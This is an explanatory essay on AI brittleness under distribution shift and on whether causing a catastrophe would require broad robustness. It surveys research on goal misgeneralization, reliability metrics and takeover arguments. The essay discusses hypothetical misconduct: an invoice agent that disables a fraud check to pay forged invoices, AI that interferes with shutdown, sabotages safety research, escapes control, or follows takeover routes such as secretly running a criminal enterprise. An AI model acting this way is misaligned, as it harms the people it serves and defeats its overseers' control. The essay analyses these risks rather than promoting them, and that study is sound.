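# Could dangerously capable AI systems still be brittle under distribution shift?

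## What brittleness, distribution shift and dangerous capability mean

An AI system is brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions but fails sharply after a change that should not matter, or that a competent agent would handle. A highly skilled system can still be brittle. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, loses to a strategy simple enough for strong amateurs to copy. Robustness, the opposite of brittleness, means continuing to perform well when conditions change, including when an opponent changes them on purpose.

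A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI system, or someone using it, cause catastrophic harm. Many arguments about AI catastrophe assume that a system would have to become robust in general before it could cause one. If that is true, a system's strange blunders are fairly good evidence that it is far from dangerous. Otherwise, a system could have a dangerous capability and still get easy things wrong.

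### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of a system's training or testing and the conditions it meets in use. The term comes from statistics. A simple AI system learns from pairs, each made up of an input x, such as a photograph, and the right answer y, such as "cat". How often each pair turns up follows a probability distribution, and trouble can start when the pairs in use follow a different one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, sorts shifts by the part of the distribution that moves, and its examples also include a case of deliberate evasion:

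- Changed inputs, or covariate shift: the mix of inputs P(x) moves, while the right answer for a given input, P(y | x), stays put. A program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons.
- Changed base rates, or label shift: the mix of answers P(y) moves, while each answer goes on producing the same inputs. A disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.
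- A changed relation between input and answer, or concept shift: P(y | x) itself moves. Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, so a translation that is right in one place is wrong in another.
- Inputs chosen by an opponent, or adversarial inputs: someone picks x in order to make the system fail. Spammers learn what a filter catches and write messages unlike anything it has seen.

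A reworded spam message is still spam, so in the statistical sense an adversarial input is often just a changed input. It differs from ordinary change because an opponent deliberately searches for the system's weak spots, which ordinary change may or may not expose.

A system's own actions can also cause distribution shift. In one of the textbook's examples, a lender's model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender bases its decisions on footwear, applicants notice and buy Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. Any system that succeeded in changing the world on a large scale would likewise end up in conditions different from those it learned in.

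No learning method can withstand every possible shift. Suppose the inputs stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No program could detect from the inputs that its answers had become wrong. Robustness therefore always means robustness to some class of changes, and methods for handling shift start by assuming which class they face. For covariate shift, the usual correction gives each training example the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the probability of that input in use and q is its probability in training. Examples that are more common in use than in training then count for more. The correction can't account for inputs that occur in use but never in training, where q(x) is zero, because there are no such examples to reweight.

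*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when training and use do not cover the same inputs, and proposes a replacement. If a situation never came up in training, there is no earlier relation between input and answer to compare the new one with. This is normally the case when an AI system acts in a truly novel situation. How well it does then depends on whether it learned a rule that tracks the task or a shortcut, which is a rule that merely works on the training data.

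Some failures in new situations are not brittleness. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a picture of a fish. The classifier fails because "fish" is not one of its two possible answers. A classifier that reliably recognizes cats in photographs but fails on drawings of cats is a much better example of brittleness.

### Average performance, worst cases and repeated tries

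Most published scores for AI systems are averages over a set of tasks. Worst-case performance is the score on the permitted input the system handles worst, and it can be terrible even when the average is excellent. Wang and colleagues took their Go result to suggest that improving the average does not automatically improve the worst case, and that making systems robust will need a dedicated effort.

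*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the gap a mathematical form. It defines a "cliff set" as a group of tasks on which a system scores below some threshold and which a very small shift in the mix of tasks can introduce. Majumdar proves that where such sets exist, a system can meet a definition of general intelligence under one mix of tasks and fail it under another that is arbitrarily close. A small shift can only slightly lower the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and someone replaces 1% of the tasks with the hardest imaginable, the average falls by at most 0.01, so a system that fails the definition this way was already within 0.01 of failing it. But an opponent who has found the cliff set can draw every input from it, and the system's average then drops to its score on those tasks.

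Capability, in ordinary use, is what a system can do. Reliability is broader than robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety in the narrow sense of limited harm when something goes wrong. The paper borrows this account from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and applies it to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or editing a database.

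Rabanser and colleagues' formulas can give an agent a high reliability score even if it has little capability. They score robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1, so an agent that solves 30% of its tasks in both settings scores 1. For consistency, they take each task's success rate p and compute (2p − 1)², which is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets a perfect consistency score. Other formulas would separate reliability from capability differently, but the two also diverged in their data, where accuracy rose much more than reliability across 15 models released over 24 months. Their tests leave out deliberate attacks, so a good robustness score is not evidence that an agent can withstand them.

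According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, evidence, and an operating envelope, which is a stated range of users, inputs, tools and adversarial conditions. Calling a system "robust across the board" specifies no envelope, so the claim is hard to test, and two people could agree on every experiment and still disagree about whether the system is robust.

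How often an agent succeeds also depends on how many tries it gets and how many of them have to work. Programmers already had a measure called pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries at the same task. It suits code, because a programmer can test the candidates and keep one that runs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, added pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k tries. If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

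pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

*AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Over four tries, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 41% chance of succeeding every time.

The formulas hold for a single task, and applying them to an average over many tasks can mislead badly. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded eight times in a row about 2% of the time. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. As an extreme example, a system that always solves 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 80%. Its users can learn which tasks not to give it, which they couldn't do if it failed one time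 in five on every task.

Both measures are relevant to danger, but in different situations. A high pass@k is enough for someone who can check results and retry without consequences, while an operation that a single visible mistake would expose needs something closer to a high pass^k at every step.

### Capability robustness and goal robustness

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed splitting robustness, or how well a system keeps doing what its designers wanted, into two parts. Capability robustness means staying competent in new conditions, whatever the system's goal, and goal robustness means still pursuing the intended goal. A system without capability robustness stops working well in new conditions. A system with capability robustness but not goal robustness competently pursues an unintended goal. Mikulik thought this second failure was more dangerous, because a sufficiently capable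 system might interfere with attempts to shut it down.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes both failures in one agent, which had to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated landscape. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes, in an environment that initially contained an expert bot whose route the agent could copy. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. Its score was well below the roughly zero it would have earned by standing still.

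The four combinations look like this for an imagined agent that pays a company's invoices. The company wants the agent to pay what is owed and has just moved to new accounting software.

| | Goal carries over | Goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability carries over** | Learns the new software, pays what the company owes and holds back doubtful invoices | Learns the new software and empties the queue as fast as it can, forged invoices included, switching off a fraud check that slows it down |
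| **Capability does not carry over** | Looks for the invoices that the company owes, misreads the new date format and stalls | Would empty the queue regardless, but misreads the dates and stalls |

The two stalled agents may look identical from the outside. Fixing the date problem would produce a good bookkeeper in one case and an agent that could commit fraud efficiently in the other. This illustrates Mikulik's remark that more robustness is not always a good thing. If a system is pursuing a harmful goal, it is better for a new situation to confuse it than for it to stay competent.

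People disagree about how cleanly the two can be separated. Mikulik conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one commenter asked whether any capability failure could equally count as a failure to pursue the goal "do this task accurately". Another replied with the example of robots that plan by searching through possible movements. Their designers write the goal in by hand, so the goal is right, but the robots still do badly in a new setting because the search cannot find a good plan. The commenter who gave this example granted that behavior alone does not show which kind of failure occurred, since an observer who assumes that a robot plans perfectly will infer some strange goal that its clumsy movements serve.

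Extra evidence can help show whether an agent failed because it lacked the skill or because it had the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if it performs well after a little tuning, quick compared with learning from scratch. If a brief adjustment gets the agent to visit the spheres correctly, it already had the skill and its goal was at fault. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical test instead. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is a device following a fixed rule. If the path is more probable under the first assumption but the reward is low, the agent has the wrong goal. Both tests are easier to apply in a toy world than to a large commercial model, where there is no obvious limit to the goals that might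 explain its behavior.

### The premise as an argument

With these terms in place, the assumption behind many catastrophe arguments can take an explicit form:

1. Causing a catastrophe requires some capability X, such as outmaneuvering the people and institutions that would try to prevent it.
2. Having X means succeeding in many conditions that the system did not meet in training.
3. Therefore, a system that could cause a catastrophe is broadly robust.

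The argument depends mainly on the step from "many" to "broadly". A system might succeed in many unfamiliar conditions and still fail sharply in others, and whether anyone could find those failures in time to use them is a separate question. The word "could" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the system would succeed once in a hundred attempts, or that it would succeed reliably. Even if the argument is sound, it supports only capability robustness and gives no reason to expect that the system would keep the goal its designers intended.

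People also argue in the other direction, citing AI's present unreliability as a reason to doubt the danger. *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that some claims about AI, including the claim that it is on track to be able to cause human extinction, depend on systems being more reliable than the evidence supports.

How well the argument works depends on what "catastrophe" means. Its second premise is most plausible for a takeover, in which an AI system gains control against the will of the people who run it. The system would have to act for a long time, against opposition, in circumstances that no training set contains, and with nobody to correct its mistakes.

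A human user who wants to cause mass harm, by contrast, can choose when to use the system, throw away bad output and do by hand whatever the system does badly. The system then has to succeed only at the part the user could not manage alone, perhaps in conditions quite close to those of its training.

A system may need no special capability to cause a large accident, only authority over something important. Pan and colleagues describe how such a failure can start small. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician carries it out, although no single component seems to have failed. Langosco and colleagues regard accidents due to incompetence as the only risk from capability failures, and as probably less dangerous than an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal. How much less dangerous depends on what people have put the system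 in charge of. In such accidents, brittleness causes the harm, and the first premise does not apply.

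## The view that catastrophe requires broad robustness

Skeptics of AI takeover and researchers who expect powerful AI to end up with the wrong goals both believe that achieving something difficult in an unpredictable world requires broad robustness. The skeptics observe that current systems lack this robustness and conclude that takeover is a remote prospect. The researchers think no system could do the work companies want from AI without becoming robust, so if the companies succeed, their systems would also be dangerous.

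### From office work to takeover

Nathan Witkin argues in *AI's Reliability Gap* that current AI is too unreliable for most office work and will probably stay that way for the foreseeable future. He concludes that a system unable to do office work can't carry out the "thousands, or even millions" of precise, high-stakes actions that a takeover would need.

Witkin's evidence about current AI consists of benchmark scores from mid-2026. On TaxBench, which uses real clients' tax questions, the best model was right 78% of the time on a single try but right on all five tries only 29% of the time. LOCA-Bench varies how much material an agent has to search through. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96% of the tasks with about 8,000 tokens of material (a token is a word or part of one) but under 15% with 256,000. Another test removes information that a task requires and measures whether the agent asks for it.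 When that test first appeared, models solved 75–89% of tasks at least once in three tries with complete information, but only 4–24% when information was missing.

The forecast is weaker, and Witkin says nobody can make it with real confidence. He estimates that the computing power behind AI, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022 without making models dependable at realistic work. Recent gains came largely from training on problems with automatically checkable answers, and he cites research suggesting that this method helps much less outside mathematics and coding. He also gave great weight to the US government's suspension of access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which he expected to make AI companies more cautious even if the government reversed it. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer thanked the next version, Fable 5.1, for comments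 on a blog post, so at least some outside users had such models again by September.

Witkin's conclusion about danger depends on the step from office work to takeover, but he spends little more than a sentence on it. The step is plausible to the extent that both demand the same skills. An agent that loses track of a long file, or doesn't notice that it lacks a crucial fact, would do badly at both. But some of the difficulty is specific to office work. Witkin points out that many office tasks have no clear standard of success, and that users legitimately disagree about what a good result looks like. An AI system pursuing its own goal wouldn't need to satisfy users, so it could remain poor at office work while getting better at plans whose success is easy to measure.

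Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, relies on Witkin's essay and on the agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, so the two essays share much of their evidence. Skorburg adds a closer look at what a takeover would involve, through four possible routes:

- AI systems make themselves indispensable to officials, and keep effective strategies going despite failures and opposition.
- An AI system runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught.
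- AI systems behave well for a long time and then turn on people, once robots can do without human supply chains.
- An AI system compromises every computer on Earth at once.

Skorburg argues that a takeover by any of these routes would require an AI reliable enough to carry it out. He thinks the gap between capability and reliability protects against takeover "for now" but will eventually close.

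Skorburg describes how Waymo closed such a gap. It began testing its self-driving taxis, with safety drivers aboard, in parts of suburban Phoenix that had new roads on a grid and predictable sunshine. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Businesses also limit the conditions in which their AI agents work. Skorburg cites a survey by Pan et al. (2026), a different group from the reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie, in which 68% of the deployed agents they could measure took at most ten steps before a human intervened. An AI system attempting a takeover would not have such limited conditions, because its opponents would help determine what it faced. Reliability under limited conditions is therefore only weak evidence of the kind of reliability a takeover would need.

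### The arithmetic of an unbroken chain

The skeptics' point about thousands of steps can be written as a formula. If a plan has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. The formula for pass^k is the same, except that k counts repeated tries at one task rather than steps in one plan.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 1,000,000 steps |
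|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 90% | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99999% | 99.99% | 90% |

At 99% per step, a system would complete the thousand-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts. So the skeptics are right that a system can do very well at each step and still almost always fail at a long plan. But their reassurance is fragile, because cutting the failure rate from one step in 100 to one in 10,000 would make the same plan likely to succeed. Someone who tracked only completed long plans would see almost no change for most of that improvement, then a rapid rise.

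Using benchmark scores as values of p in the formula would also be a mistake, because a benchmark task usually takes many steps itself. The best model that Witkin lists on a test of banking support completed about 37% of its tasks. If each task took 50 steps and failed whenever any step failed, the model would be succeeding at about 98% of the steps.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, that none can be retried, and that all are necessary. Dropping independence alone can change the result enormously. A system that gets 99% of steps right on average over many attempts at a thousand-step plan will complete the plan 99% of the time if it fails at every step in one attempt out of a hundred and is flawless in the rest, but it will never complete the plan if it always gets the same ten steps wrong. A brittle system is more like the second case, since its failures are concentrated in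 particular conditions. Its success depends less on its average accuracy than on whether the plan requires it to operate in a condition it cannot handle.

An agent that notices a failed step can often try again, unless the failure has alerted somebody or destroyed something. And few plans consist entirely of indispensable steps. Skorburg grants that blocking one of the four routes to takeover leaves the others open. But having several complete plans doesn't help much if each is a long series of steps that must all succeed, and ways around individual steps would help much more. Four independent plans that each have a 0.004% chance of success have a combined chance of under 0.02%.

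Some skeptics argue that AI takeover is unlikely because it requires several improbable conditions in the world, rather than because the AI's errors would compound. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that AI would have to want hard power, be physically able to defeat or deter militaries, and face humans careless enough to let it. Steckler, a former company commander in the US Army, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, similarly argues that a coordinated worldwide attack would need impossible logistics to escape detection.

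A more reliable AI would still face these obstacles, so this argument doesn't depend on the reliability gap. Like the chain, though, it is weakened by treating the obstacles as independent. Steckler allows that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but he relies on the combination to stop it. A system able to overcome one obstacle is more likely than average to overcome the next, so multiplying separate estimates can understate its chance of overcoming them all.

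### The argument from novel science

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett start from what AI may come to do, not from what it gets wrong now. Their report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) assumes that AI will become able to do original science on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. They reason roughly as follows:

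1. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows in advance which actions will achieve it.
2. The work keeps producing obstacles unlike any the system met in training. The Manhattan Project's scientists, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do calculations that are otherwise too complicated.
3. No system could store a ready-made response to every obstacle. It takes less computation to store the desired outcome and work out a response when an obstacle appears, and this also works for kinds of obstacle that nobody foresaw.
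4. A system that can do the science will therefore act much like a pursuer of outcomes, or in their phrase will be approximately "consequentialist".
5. Training that rewards behavior does not settle which outcome the system pursues, so by default it will pursue one that its developers didn't intend.

Gillen and Barnett define a consequentialist goal as one whose success depends only on how things turn out. If S is the later state of the world, A the earlier actions and G success at the goal, then P(G | S, A) = P(G | S). Once the later state is known, the earlier actions give no further information about success. "Cure this patient" roughly fits the definition, but "always act kindly" does not. They expect real systems to combine goals about outcomes with constraints like "always act kindly", but they think a system searching creatively for ways to reach an outcome will tend to find loopholes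 in the constraints.

In other words, they expect capability robustness without goal robustness.

They treat robustness as a matter of degree. Their example is a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. They claim only that a system able to do hard science must be robust enough to do it. They support this inductively, arguing that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a goal will probably overcome another of roughly the same kind.

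Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how far we can extend this induction. The rule treats every possible success rate as equally likely before any evidence. After a hundred successes and no failures, it puts the chance of overcoming the next obstacle at 101/102, or about 99%, but the chance of overcoming all of the next thousand at only 101/1,101, or about 9%. Researchers can tolerate those odds because they can usually run another experiment when one fails, but a secret operation may not get a second chance.

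The phrase "of roughly the same class" also limits the conclusion. Curing cancer presents countless unfamiliar obstacles, but it doesn't involve an opponent who studies the research system's mistakes in order to exploit them. Gillen and Barnett note that opponents do something like this when they seek out the strategies a system has the least experience with. So the argument gives good reason to expect robustness to the surprises of research, but much weaker reason to expect robustness in general.

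Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, had made a shorter version of the argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Soares says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of how it works internally. He argues that long projects in the real world keep going wrong, so a system that completes them must repeatedly adjust its actions to reach some target. That target need not be the one its developers trained it on, he adds, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants.

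MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) goes further and describes long-term problem-solving as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. The example also shows how narrow this persistence can be, since Stockfish can only play chess. The Go program KataGo also plays to win, yet it has a weakness that amateurs can exploit. MIRI expects weak AI systems to be subhuman at some skills and superhuman at others, and strong ones to fall well outside the human range.

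Gillen and Barnett wrote in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 were useful mostly for tasks close to their training and often failed when they met novel obstacles. Witkin says much the same about the models of 2026, but they disagree about what to expect next. A reviewer of Soares's post observed that people worried about AI risk are relieved when models don't persist with long-term goals, while people in the technology business see this as a problem to fix. If the skeptics are right that unreliability prevents a takeover, companies are spending heavily on making models more reliable, which would remove that protection.

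That reviewer also listed ways in which a persistent system might still be safe. It might care enough about integrity to put it ahead of its task when the two conflict. Its persistence might not extend to turning against people. Or developers might keep humans involved in long projects and never build a system that completes them alone. All of these possibilities are consistent with the link between robustness and completing such projects alone.

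Mathematics gives a stronger reason to doubt that link. Gillen and Barnett's examples of large-scale original work include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and AI now produces major mathematical results. After one such result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, Kruer argued that current models still fail or cheat when a familiar kind of task changes slightly. Kruer considers pure mathematics the best possible case for AI, because a theorem's statement defines exactly what counts as success and a program can check the proof. Kruer's evidence is mostly experience and argument, not measurement. But if this account is right, a system can do original work in a field with a dependable checker without being broadly robust. The argument from novel science would then apply mainly to projects like curing cancer, where the obstacles are more varied and the only final test is whether patients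 recover.

### Outcompeting humans

Ryan Greenblatt's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (Redwood Research, 2025) separates three things a misaligned system might do: sabotage security or safety research while doing its assigned job, escape its developers' control, or take over the world. Greenblatt argues that takeover would certainly require a very capable system, even if the developers were reckless and escape was easy, because the system would still have to outcompete humans.

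Outcompeting people requires some robustness that curing a disease does not, because people who realized what was happening would look for the system's weaknesses and try to exploit them. But the system would only have to make fewer fatal mistakes than its opponents, and humans make many. It could also survive having a weakness that nobody found in time. Greenblatt's claim therefore supports the view that catastrophe requires very high capability more directly than the view that it requires robustness in every condition.

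Greenblatt also describes how unreliability protects people before any contest begins. Companies seldom give AI much authority where mistakes would be serious, and they have humans check its output. As systems become more capable, he expects companies to run them autonomously and on a massive scale, so his rough guesses at the risk rise steeply. For a developer that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, he puts the risk from AI that triples the speed of AI research at about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. His figure is 5% for AI that speeds up the research tenfold and 25% for AI that is just able to automate it completely. He calls the numbers very uncertain, but by these guesses the danger grows well before any system is robust in every respect.

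### Misuse, accidents and slower harms

All these arguments are strongest for a takeover by an AI system acting on its own. Witkin's essay extends the conclusion to extinction in general, whether or not the AI intends it, but the chain of steps does not support that, because a person who misuses AI can correct its mistakes along the way. Nielsen (2025) argues that many people make this mistake, dismissing existential risk altogether because they find rogue AI implausible. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies.

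The argument from novel science does not cover misuse either, because it is about systems that pursue outcomes their developers did not intend. A system that faithfully did whatever its user asked would raise none of Gillen and Barnett's worries about goals, but it could still design a weapon if asked.

Unreliability adds to the danger of accidents. Skorburg considers extinction very unlikely but thinks a catastrophe that humanity could recover from seems likely, for instance through AI-assisted cyberattacks or unreliable agents connected to weapons and infrastructure. Steckler also regards poorly controlled AI in military settings as a large and present threat. Neither treats the unlikelihood of takeover as a reason to worry less about AI in general.

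Skorburg worries most about accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to cope. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes these from decisive risks, such as a takeover. Skorburg thinks the reliability gap protects against decisive risks but increases accumulative ones. He expects organizations to rebuild their work around what AI can do in order to get reliable results from unreliable systems, and some of what they hand over to AI will be hard to take back.

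## The view that greater capability brings robustness with it

Brittleness may be only a stage that AI systems pass through. They all have to deal with the same world, so perhaps the capable ones will converge on accurate models of it. A world model is internal information from which someone could predict a system's surroundings and the effects of its actions. A system with a good enough world model would seldom fail badly when conditions changed, because it could use the model to work out what the change implied. If this view is right, most of today's strange blunders will disappear before any system becomes dangerous.

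### Errors that reality corrects

A well-known argument for this view comes from people who think such robustness makes AI more dangerous. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when some AI system starts to work well in domains far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects this because "good capabilities form something like an attractor well". He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and that these lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about adding up apples. A system that has learned some of the lessons will therefore tend to learn the rest. He adds that it need not redesign itself to do so, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

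Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky described the mechanism more concretely in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in his review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. When a false belief leads a system to make wrong predictions, "reality hits back." During training, each wrong prediction triggers an adjustment, which usually fits with the rest of what the system has learned about prediction. Nothing similar corrects goals. If a system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend but behaves well in every tested case, no observation contradicts that goal. Soares calls the goal a free parameter of the attractor well, because accurate thinking is useful whatever the system is trying to achieve.

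Both use human evolution as their example. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans never adopted that as their goal, as the invention of birth control shows. Their skills, however, carried over to problems none of their ancestors had faced, such as landing on the Moon.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy with human evolution. As Byrnes summarizes the argument, humans pass on far more ideas than any other animal, and language models already resemble humans in this respect, so no comparable leap is still ahead. Pope's case rests partly on the claim that what animals learn during their lives dies with them. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls this account of evolutionary history misleading. Byrnes objects instead that passing on ideas is only one part of progress. People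 also have to select the good ideas and keep building on them, and Byrnes thought that the public AI models of the time could hardly do this in a lasting way.

In 2024, Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion to Soares, arguing that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and is mostly pessimistic.

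These replies are mainly about goals and how suddenly AI might improve, and they don't directly challenge the idea that reality makes competent systems robust. But Byrnes's own account of progress gives a reason to doubt it, because selecting good ideas requires some way of judging them. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had a simulator that scored every game perfectly, and proof-checking software does the same for mathematics. Military strategy, law and business have no such check. Humans manage there partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are coherent. If AI systems depend more on external checks than humans do, they will become competent much faster in some fields than in others.

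Contact with reality also corrects only the mistakes that a system makes. A false belief about a situation that never comes up in training doesn't worsen the system's performance there, so the belief persists unless correcting another one happens to remove it. Because this pressure is stronger in common situations than in rare ones, it could easily produce a system that is excellent in familiar conditions but poor in unusual ones.

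Soares also says that a system needn't fall far into the well to do impressive things. Humans are better than chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills, yet they still reason rather badly by absolute standards. By his account, then, a system might become dangerous long before contact with reality has corrected all its errors.

### What withstanding a shift requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, turn part of this intuition into a theorem. Regret is the gap between an agent's expected score and the best possible one. They prove that an agent whose regret stays within a bound across a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model describes both which things tend to occur together and what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them.

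A small example shows why. Suppose an agent predicts whether hospital patients will develop a complication, scoring 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It has no information about individual patients, but doctors tell it what they have done to each ward. In truth, 80% of infected patients develop the complication, and so do 25% of uninfected patients. An observer who sees only the agent's predictions can work out both figures:

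1. Imagine a ward in which everyone has the infection. The best prediction for each patient is "complication", because 80% is more than half. So far, the observer learns only that the rate is above 50%.
2. Doctors give a random share s of this ward a drug that always prevents the complication. The rate falls to 0.8 × (1 − s), which reaches 50% when s is 37.5%. A perfect agent changes its prediction at exactly that point, so the observer can calculate the original rate as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.
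3. In a ward without infections, the best prediction is "no complication". A random share s now receives a contaminated drug that always causes the complication. The rate rises to 0.25 + 0.75s, and the prediction changes when s is one third. From this the observer can recover the 25%.
4. The two wards differ only in whether doctors had introduced or removed the infection, so the infection must be a cause of the complication. If the complication caused the infection instead, introducing or removing the infection would leave the complication rate unchanged.

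Hospital records alone could not have settled the last point, because they are compatible with causation in either direction. An agent that had learned only the correlation would have no sound basis for its predictions once doctors had cured everyone's infection.

Real agents make mistakes, which makes the observer's estimates less precise. Suppose the agent's expected score may fall short of the best by up to 0.04. If the complication rate is r, a wrong prediction lowers the expected score by |2r − 1|, so the agent can predict wrongly and stay within this bound whenever r is between 48% and 52%. In the infected ward, its prediction may then change anywhere between s = 35% and s = 40%, and the observer's estimate of the 80% rate may be anywhere from about 77% to 83%. A looser bound would allow a larger error, which could hide weak causes. The observer couldn't detect an infection that raised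 the rate only from 79% to 80%.

Richens and Everitt prove the general result for almost all tasks of this kind, and find that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out a good policy for any goal defined over the same variables. This fits Soares's picture of the goal as a free parameter, because the knowledge that makes an agent robust would be just as useful for pursuing an unintended goal.

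The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with every shift caused by directly changing a variable in its environment, and with every random mixture of such shifts. Its decisions must not affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has happened. This makes the result stronger, since an agent without that information would need at least as much knowledge to cope.

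### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. It assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and that, for any goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

Their proof gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Imagine a robot in front of a door that sometimes sticks. It can raise its left arm and achieve the goal if the door opens on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and achieve it if the door opens more often than that. The robot cannot change the odds, so to do well it has to pick the likelier outcome. If it changes arms when k reaches about 70, an observer can infer that the door opens on about 70% of pushes. Repeating this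 for every situation, action and result gives the observer a complete model of the environment. If P is the true probability of some result, then

error in the estimate of P ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent is half as likely to succeed as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) on goals of up to 101 steps, its behavior must encode a 50% probability to within 10 percentage points. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error shrinks to 1 percentage point. An agent that pursues long goals therefore needs an accurate world model even if it often fails at them, while an agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no world model.

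The formula gives a much looser bound for rare events, relative to their probability. If a result has a probability of 0.1%, the same agent with 101-step goals could be off by about 0.6 percentage points, six times that probability, so it could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, however much experience they had and however long the goals were, so they did not satisfy any useful bound on worst-case performance. The researchers still recovered world models from the agents with low average error. In this small setting, an accurate world model did not prevent total failure at particular goals.

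*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose some actions at random and to agents that see only part of their environment, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The 2025 version already allowed the environment to behave randomly. The extension works because the goals refer to the true state of the world, which the agent may be unable to see. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds. In an extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent could perform perfectly without any information about the world behind its observations. This exception may matter in practice, because people can reward or correct an AI system only for what they or their instruments detect.

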